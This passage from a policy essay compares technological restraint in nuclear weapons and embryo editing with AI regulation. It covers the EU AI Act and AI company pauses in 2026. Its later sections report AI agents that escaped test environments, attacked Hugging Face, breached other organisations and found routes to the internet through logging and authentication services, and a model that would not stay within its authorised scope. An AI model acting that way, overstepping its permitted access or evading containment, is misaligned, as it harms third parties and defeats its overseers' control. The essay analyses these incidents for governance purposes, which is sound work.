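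The United States also reduced demand by promising to defend its allies, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs fairly quickly, but the American guarantee gave them much of the protection without the expense. In Mechanize's terms, the guarantee was a substitute that governments had deliberately created.

### Countries that changed course

Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb from 1945 and considered an arsenal of about 100 small weapons. It gave up the idea in the 1960s. The bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, many Swedes opposed it, and the government thought the United States would probably help if the Soviet Union attacked.

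Pressure from an ally can obstruct a weapons programme, as it did in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began the programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country, and arranged to buy a plutonium plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would put the whole security relationship at risk, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976.

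South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It had six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990 and disclosed in 1993. When it dismantled them, the war in Angola was ending, Soviet power was collapsing, and the white minority government wanted to end the country's isolation before handing over power.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept the codes needed to use them. Ukraine sent them to Russia by 1996 in exchange for money, reactor fuel and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Even if Ukraine could not easily have made the warheads usable, other governments may conclude that such promises offer little protection.

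North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and years of sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more.

### How much the treaty mattered

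In all four countries that gave up weapons or programmes, the government had strong reasons besides the treaty, so the treaty's own effect is hard to measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's review of 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

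Countries choose whether to join a treaty, so comparing members with non-members is misleading. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want the bomb, and that 8 of them stay out of a treaty along with 12 countries that don't want it. Among the 20 outsiders, 40% want the bomb, against 2.5% of the 80 members. The treaty looks very effective, even if it has changed no country's plans. Researchers also have few cases to study, and governments hide their weapons programmes, so reclassifying a handful of countries can change a study's result.

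Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to solve the problem in 2016 by estimating how likely each country was to join the treaty in each year, then comparing members with similar non-members. They estimated that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for a non-member and 1.14% for a member. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, and Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that unmeasured factors would need quite large effects to reverse it. But governments have the most reason to hide the most important factor, how much they want the bomb.

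The treaty therefore probably reduced the number of countries that pursued nuclear weapons, though nobody can say confidently by how much. It worked alongside alliances, inspections and export controls, so it is easier to show that these measures had an effect together than to isolate the treaty's share. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but the measures helped to stop South Korea, and probably several other countries, from acquiring them. They also delayed some of the countries that succeeded and redirected nuclear work towards power stations. The 1963 test ban moved most testing underground. The rules on nuclear technology, including routine inspections of civilian industry, are stricter than those on almost any other technology.

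### Arms control in 2026

Governments have had less success restraining the countries that already have the bomb. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, but SIPRI expects it to start rising, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly and countries are deploying new ones faster.

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections had already lapsed after the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Vladimir Putin offered to keep the main limits for another year, but the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*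 reports that Trump declined, preferring a new agreement that included China. Trump has also threatened to resume nuclear testing.

China has little reason to accept a limit now. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia. The Pentagon projects more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026). When Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed only to "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with an agreement to warn one another of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both China and the United States, but those two have none with each other.

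"Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them," Trump said after the summit. South Africa gave up its weapons, but by then they had lost most of their purpose. It seems much easier to persuade a government not to build nuclear weapons than to make it give up an arsenal it relies on.

The restraint on more countries getting nuclear weapons could weaken too. In May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI reports that Germany and other European countries want France and Britain to supplement the American guarantee of nuclear protection. If allies lose faith in such guarantees, some may want their own nuclear weapons, even if inspections continue.

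### He Jiankui and the ban on edited babies

Scientists can change an embryo's DNA with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. If the embryo grows into a person, that person's descendants can inherit the change, along with any mistakes. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

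In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors can already prevent an HIV-positive father from infecting his child. A third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison on a charge that Wired's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025) describes as "illegal medical practices". In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

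Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Countries adopted these rules largely without a binding world treaty. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that three cell and gene therapy organisations have also jointly called for a 10-year global ban on heritable editing.

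### Companies that want to try again

Companies have since challenged the norm for the first time. NPR (2025) reported that Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, was the first to publicly announce a company that aimed to create gene-edited babies. She named it Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and later renamed it Manhattan Genomics. Bootstrap Bio, in California, had similar plans. Both companies soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

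Tie then founded Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how the company's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases and test which editing tools correct the mutation. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considering experiments with edited embryos meant for pregnancy.

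The best-funded company is Preventive, in San Francisco, whose backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Business Standard (2025) reports that it had raised about $30 million and was considering other jurisdictions because of the American ban. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it will not attempt a pregnancy until research shows the method is safe. KQED reports that he has suggested editing could one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle. In the United States, a cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) alone costs well over $10,000, so the price of editing would not be much of a barrier.

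For now, few people need embryo editing to avoid disease, because clinics can test IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. NPR interviewed a couple who donated embryos to Origin and invested in it. The woman carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer, and each of her embryos has an even chance of inheriting it. With six embryos, such a couple would have a 98% chance of at least one without the mutation. But many couples get fewer embryos, and not every pregnancy succeeds. This couple lost the pregnancy from their one healthy embryo. The cases where editing is the only way to have a healthy biological child are mostly rare, such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis.

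Demand could be much stronger for traits such as height or intelligence. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are in the business of "baby improvement", though Tie denies this about Origin. Other companies already screen embryos for IQ and height. Choosing the best of six embryos is limited to the gene combinations that chance has produced, whereas editing could in principle add changes that neither parent carries. Thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on such traits, so editing for them remains a distant prospect, but it would give parents a reason to compete.

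The bans have come close to stopping the births of children from edited embryos. The three children from He Jiankui's experiment are still the only ones publicly confirmed. But most scientists think the method is premature and may never be safe, so many would have held back without a law. Restraint will be harder to maintain if researchers show that editing is reliable.

The bans have also redirected work towards laboratory research and towards treating patients after birth, where regulators have approved a CRISPR therapy for sickle cell disease. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports a death in a Chinese trial for a condition that was not life-threatening. An editing error in this kind of treatment can kill the patient, but her descendants would not normally inherit it. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically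 modified babies*, quotes Harrington's argument that editing the genes of an adult who is already sick is difficult and usually cannot reverse the damage.

The American ban prevents the FDA from reviewing applications to use edited embryos, so it sets few conditions on their use. A company that wanted supervision would have to seek it abroad. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics in loosely regulated countries serve patients from strict ones. A ban on even reviewing applications may therefore work well only until someone is ready to proceed.

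### Lists of technologies left undeveloped

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that the world leaves many valuable technologies undeveloped. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering, and vaccines against group A strep, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials of the vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. She also lists the genetic modification of humans, which she notes countries barely pursue despite having no explicit agreement to hold back. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people assume.

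Such lists disprove the claim that people always build whatever would be useful. They cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the cases were chosen for being successes. Twenty successes would be a high rate out of 25 attempts but a low one out of 1,000. The same objection applies to nuclear weapons and embryo editing, which are among the most famous cases on any such list. Sandberg's survey is more balanced because it includes bans that failed.

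The selection also works in the other direction, because an invention that nobody pursued usually leaves no patent, prototype or company, and historians can easily overlook it. Some entries on a list of restrained technologies may be ones that nobody much wanted, as Grace allows for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others may not be cases of restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest such programme in history for nearly 20 years. Someone compiling a list in 1985 might have counted it among the countries that held back.

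### Which conditions hold for AI

The restraints on nuclear weapons and embryo editing are quite different. The main obstacles to building a bomb are the scarce material and large facilities it requires, while the main obstacles to producing edited babies are a taboo and weak demand. The table compares both cases with training the most advanced AI models and with copying a model that already exists.

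| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Edited embryos | Training frontier AI | Copying a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | No | Yes, advanced chips | No |
| Visible facilities | Mostly | No, an ordinary clinic is enough | Yes, large data centres | No |
| Few actors | Yes | No, thousands of clinics | Yes, for now | No |
| Shared taboo | Strong against use, weaker against possession | Strong | Little | Little |
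| Weak demand | Yes, in most countries | Yes, so far | No | No |

The last column gives the strongest support for the argument that AI spreads more easily. The Quillette essay emphasises that once a model or technique exists, the barriers to reproducing or retraining it are far lower than for nuclear technology. A finished model is a file that can be downloaded and used without repeating the training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium. The essay adds that no regulatory regime has ever completely contained a powerful technology, and that the Soviet Union duplicated the American bomb within four years. But complete containment is a demanding standard, and the ninth nuclear state did not appear until 61 years after the first.

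The case for control is strongest for training AI models. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and only a few companies can supply its chips. Centrifuge enrichment plants are much easier to hide, because they can be compact and draw far less power. But inspectors would find it harder to tell what an AI data centre was doing, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve a harmless one. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could check against the developer's account. This would be roughly equivalent to measuring uranium, but developers would have to accept it and inspectors would have to know where the chips are.

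Neither case gives much reason to expect that demand for AI can be reduced. The American nuclear guarantee worked because it gave allies most of what they wanted from a bomb. A comparable arrangement for AI would have to share the benefits with countries and companies that held back, for instance through shared use of a closely supervised model. The NPT made a similar offer with civilian nuclear technology. But a company that sells access to its best model would lose revenue by accepting such a deal, whereas few governments expected to make money from warheads.

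Better designs have reduced the amount of uranium or plutonium in a bomb, but physics sets a minimum, so IAEA inspectors can look for much the same amount for decades. AI has no known minimum of this kind. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a developer could reproduce that result four years later with about an 80th of the original compute. A limit on large training runs would then still cover the newest models, but much smaller data centres could produce the abilities that first justified the limit.

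## The EU AI Act and the speed of lawmaking

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which AI models need the closest supervision. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021, and some of its rules will not apply until August 2028. This timeline is a strong example for people who think law is too slow to control technology.

### Why law lags behind technology

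The American legal scholar Gary Marchant described the pacing problem in a 2011 book chapter on the growing gap between new technologies and the law. He argued that the gap exists because legislators write laws for the technology of their day and rarely revise them, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. The speed of technology is therefore only part of the cause, and a government can speed up its own procedures.

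Faster procedures would not solve the dilemma that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much has been built around the technology that change is slow and expensive. Legislators in 1900 could not have predicted what cars would do to cities, however quickly they acted, and removing cars from a city built around them is hard. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can cheaply reverse, much like Taleb's short plans with frequent exits.

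Azhar describes the lag as an "exponential gap" between fast-changing technology and slower-changing institutions. In a Cambridge talk, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022), he argued that it is hard to slow the technologies, because a country that refuses them loses to its competitors and misses the benefits. But he thought people can shape the direction in which technologies develop, and that institutions can catch up after an "adjustment period". He gave the modest examples of a badge that makers of internet-connected devices could earn by promising security updates, and the regulatory sandboxes that bank regulators have already opened.

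Azhar's two diverging lines are only a metaphor, since nobody has a unit for institutional change that could be plotted on the same axis as computing power. But one can measure how long it takes to make a law and how much a technology changes in that time.

### Seven years of one law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
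| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| July 2026 | An amending law postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the general-purpose duties |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
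| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If time horizons doubled every 207 days, close to METR's first estimate of seven months, they would have doubled about 5.8 times in that period, and AI models would have become able to do tasks about 55 times as long. The 16-month postponement of the rules for hiring and credit scoring adds another 2.4 doublings at the same rate, or four if horizons now double every four months.

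A 55-fold change in AI can leave most of a draft law up to date. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, so software for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. This part of the draft aged well, because software that unfairly rejects applicants raises much the same problem whatever model it runs on.

The proposal was poorly suited to models without a particular purpose. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a general-purpose model to a jet engine, which a manufacturer can put into many kinds of aircraft. The proposal covered the systems but not the models inside them. National governments began drafting text on general-purpose AI in late 2021, but the issue became urgent only after ChatGPT. According to *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*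 (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025), the EU then accelerated its negotiations to cover such models. The final law has a separate chapter on them.

The long negotiation over the EU AI Act, which people usually cite as proof that the law was too slow, gave legislators time to learn what they were regulating. This is the advantage of waiting in Collingridge's dilemma. If the EU had finished in 18 months, it would have passed the Act just before ChatGPT appeared, with thin rules for general-purpose models or none. Legislators were also lucky that ChatGPT appeared before they reached political agreement in December 2023, because otherwise they would have needed a second law.

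An older law dealt with ChatGPT much faster. In March 2023, four months after its release, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data under privacy rules the EU adopted in 2016. OpenAI withdrew the service, added privacy notices and an age check, and returned about a month later. Currie and colleagues cite the Italian ban as an example of the pacing problem, and they reject the American judge Frank Easterbrook's view that general legal principles are enough for new technologies. The case partly supports Easterbrook, because a general law written without chatbots in mind briefly stopped one and then attached conditions to it. But the law covered only privacy, so the authority could not have required OpenAI to test whether its model helped people make weapons.

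Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending law gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Executives of dozens of European companies had also publicly asked for a two-year pause. No advance in AI caused the postponement. The pacing problem here was mostly the kind Marchant attributed to slow institutions, though lobbying also contributed.

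The postponement will have a lasting effect on some systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Hiring software that a company launches in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

These changes took only eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to their entry into force. The same law banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Amending a law is easier than writing the first one, and few politicians will defend "nudification" apps. Still, the 39 months were partly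 due to the breadth of the original law, and legislators who agree on a narrow ban can act in about a year.

### The compute threshold

The Act uses training compute to help identify general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this group, and the Commission can add a model that used less compute.

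Legislators expected the threshold to go out of date. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The EU could therefore change the threshold in well under a year without passing a new law. The Commission has a similar power to add to the list of high-risk uses.

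The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

The number of models above the threshold has grown quickly. In July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed it, and outside estimates added a few more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) puts the total at about 30 in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Smooth growth from 30 to 165 would put the total at about 65 in December 2026. The total is a rough guide to how many models the EU supervises, because some are not sold in the EU and developers often keep their training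 compute secret. Epoch AI had to infer the figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from its benchmark scores.

Raising the threshold tenfold would only halve the number of models it covers by the end of 2028. The same forecast gives a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by then. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using this kind of rule must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

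A higher threshold would also miss more small developers, who need less compute every year to match older models. The current threshold therefore covers some models that are not among the most advanced and misses some that can do what GPT-4 did.

Which fault matters more depends on the danger. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models improve. This suits a regulator that has few staff and worries about abilities nobody has seen before, but it does not suit a fixed danger. For example, a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous after better models appear.

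### The code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused.

The code mostly specifies what a company must do rather than what its model may be able to do. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment that requires developers to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and compute. These requirements do not go out of date when time horizons double, but a company could fill every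 post and still release a dangerous model.

The code was about two months late. The technical standards meant to serve a similar purpose for high-risk systems took so long that they helped cause the postponement. Legislators left the details to experts and standards bodies, which made the rules easier to update but also made the law depend on those groups finishing on time.

### The first four months of enforcement

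The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission nevertheless describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training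 data nor joined the informal talks.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Act's duties might therefore not cover the model behind the attack. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

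This gap is better evidence for the pace argument than the missing chapter on general-purpose models, because legislators had not fixed it before the harm occurred. They had written a product law, which is based on the faulty assumption that danger begins when a product reaches customers. Legislators can correct that assumption, however. According to the Chinese commentary, a new Illinois law lists development among the activities it covers, although the main disclosure duties in American state laws still begin at release.

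The Commission pursued the case anyway, and on 6 November it sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reported similar incidents. Virkkunen told reporters that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the plans, who said formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. They thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information.

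Four months is too short to judge a regulator, but its small staff is a concern. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. A government can fix both problems through funding and recruitment, without being able to predict AI.

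So far the Act has stopped a few practices, at least on the legal market, and attached conditions to the sale of general-purpose models. It was never meant to stop the most advanced models, most of which come from American companies, and there is little sign that it has delayed or redirected their development.

### Rules that need no forecast

A late law is useless only if its rules depend on predicting what the technology will be able to do, or if irreversible harm occurs before the law takes effect. Many rules do not require such predictions.

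| Kind of rule | Example | What legislators must know in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a practice | Social scoring | That the practice is harmful | Companies can disguise it |
| Limit on an input | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | How compute relates to danger | The relation changes |
| Required process | Testing by outside experts | Very little about AI's abilities | Someone must check the results |
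| Liability | Payment for harm from defective software | Very little about AI's abilities | A company may be unable to pay |

The EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The rules will also apply to kinds of software that nobody has thought of yet. They give developers, who know more about their models than any legislator, a reason to anticipate dangers. But liability does little to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's model shows.

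Legislators can also refer to the best available practice instead of describing it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban on intimate images applies to a general image tool if such output is foreseeable and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. The law's introductory text describes these safeguards as measures that reflect the state of the art, so the same words require better filters as filters improve. But a company cannot be sure what the law requires until a regulator or court decides.

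*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Regulators would begin with limited information, review their rules at set intervals and revise them as they learn. The paper draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who argued in 2004 that regulation is itself a technology. If so, regulators can test and improve it, and it has side effects. For example, companies find ways around rules, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its chips for China.

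Wiener and the economist Lori Bennear have also distinguished rules that officials choose to revise from rules that adjust automatically. The Act's threshold is the first kind, so it stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. An automatic version might set it each January at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Nobody would have to agree on a new number, but a developer that kept its compute secret could distort the result.

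Automatic rules can work far faster than anyone can write them. High-speed automated trading probably contributed to a brief crash in the American stock market in May 2010. Regulators then took months to design new circuit breakers, which pause trading within seconds when a price moves too sharply. A similar rule for AI could require a company to halt a test as soon as an agent connects to a system outside its permitted area. Regulators could write such a rule without forecasting what agents will be able to do next year, but it would need monitoring that the agents cannot evade.

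Adaptive rules also have drawbacks. Companies that spent money preparing for the high-risk duties due in August 2026 did worse than those that waited. If companies expect postponements, more will wait next time. This may be one reason the amending law set fixed dates rather than adopting the Commission's proposal to link them to the readiness of standards. A government that can revise a rule quickly can also weaken it quickly, as the United States did with its chip controls.

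### The slower curve of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions have to keep pace with a much slower curve than METR's. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of them. They expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades, because firms must reorganise their work to benefit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines.

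Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's availability is weak evidence of how much it is used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

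Adoption has recently grown more, but not as fast as time horizons. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would double in about 28 months, while METR's horizons double in about four. Over the 39 months that the AI Act took, adoption would grow less than threefold, compared with 55-fold for time horizons. The comparison is crude, since a share cannot exceed 100% and a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI once a week or for everything. But a legislature that must deal with AI in hiring, lending or medicine has much more time than METR's graph suggests.

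Adoption is slow in these fields partly because of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor list medical device approval and the EU AI Act among the limits on how fast AI is adopted in high-stakes uses. Their argument therefore does not support the view that regulation is futile, and it is a reason not to relax the rules on the grounds that change is slow anyway.

The argument fails for risks that do not depend on wide adoption. If one criminal group can use a model to break into hospitals, it hardly matters that most hospitals do not use AI. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on customers either, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise mainly from the deployment of AI rather than its development. They could answer that running agents with a route to the internet counts as deployment, but a developer can start doing that within hours of finishing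 a model.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose to meet the dangers of AI with resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents however capable AI becomes. For example, hospitals that patch their software promptly and keep backups are safer from both human hackers and AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic restrictions could do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience works best against attacks that victims can survive and learn from. Defenders must also improve about as fast as attackers, but a hospital replaces its computers much more slowly than a developer releases new models.

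## The slowdowns at AI companies in 2026

Developers can also slow themselves down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did several times in 2026 without any law requiring it. Anthropic had begun the year by making such pauses less likely. Its safety policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional pledge. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

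In June the US Commerce Department ordered the next slowdown, using export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to new models. The department already had these powers, so it did not have to wait for Congress. Anthropic was releasing new models again within months, but the order shows that a government can act quickly on a finished model when it wants to.

### Pauses from August to November

The companies' own slowdowns came later in the year.

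| Announced | What the company slowed | How long | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model was a powerful hacker |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had breached other organisations during tests |
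| Late September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | An agent in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic: training of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment; no incident |
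| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Fear of misuse |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the August halt: the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The company thought Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the halt.

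The September pause was wider but even shorter. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably a misprint. OpenAI resumed training within 11 days of the 20th.

The changes that followed may matter more than the pause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but kept a few to services for logging, measurement and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they gained some form of internet access through almost every one of these services. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live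 internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. InfoCom adds that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models in a similar way two weeks earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company doing this alone would gain enough safety to justify the burden.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the model's October release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company was holding the model back and describes a new requirement for "safety cases", which are documented, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

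Anthropic's delay on 30 November differs from the others because no accident prompted it. It applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting vast amounts of text. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, having already moved dozens. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes new, highly restricted computing clusters meant to make it harder for hackers to steal model weights. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though the number does not show how serious they were.

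### The proposals for slowing together

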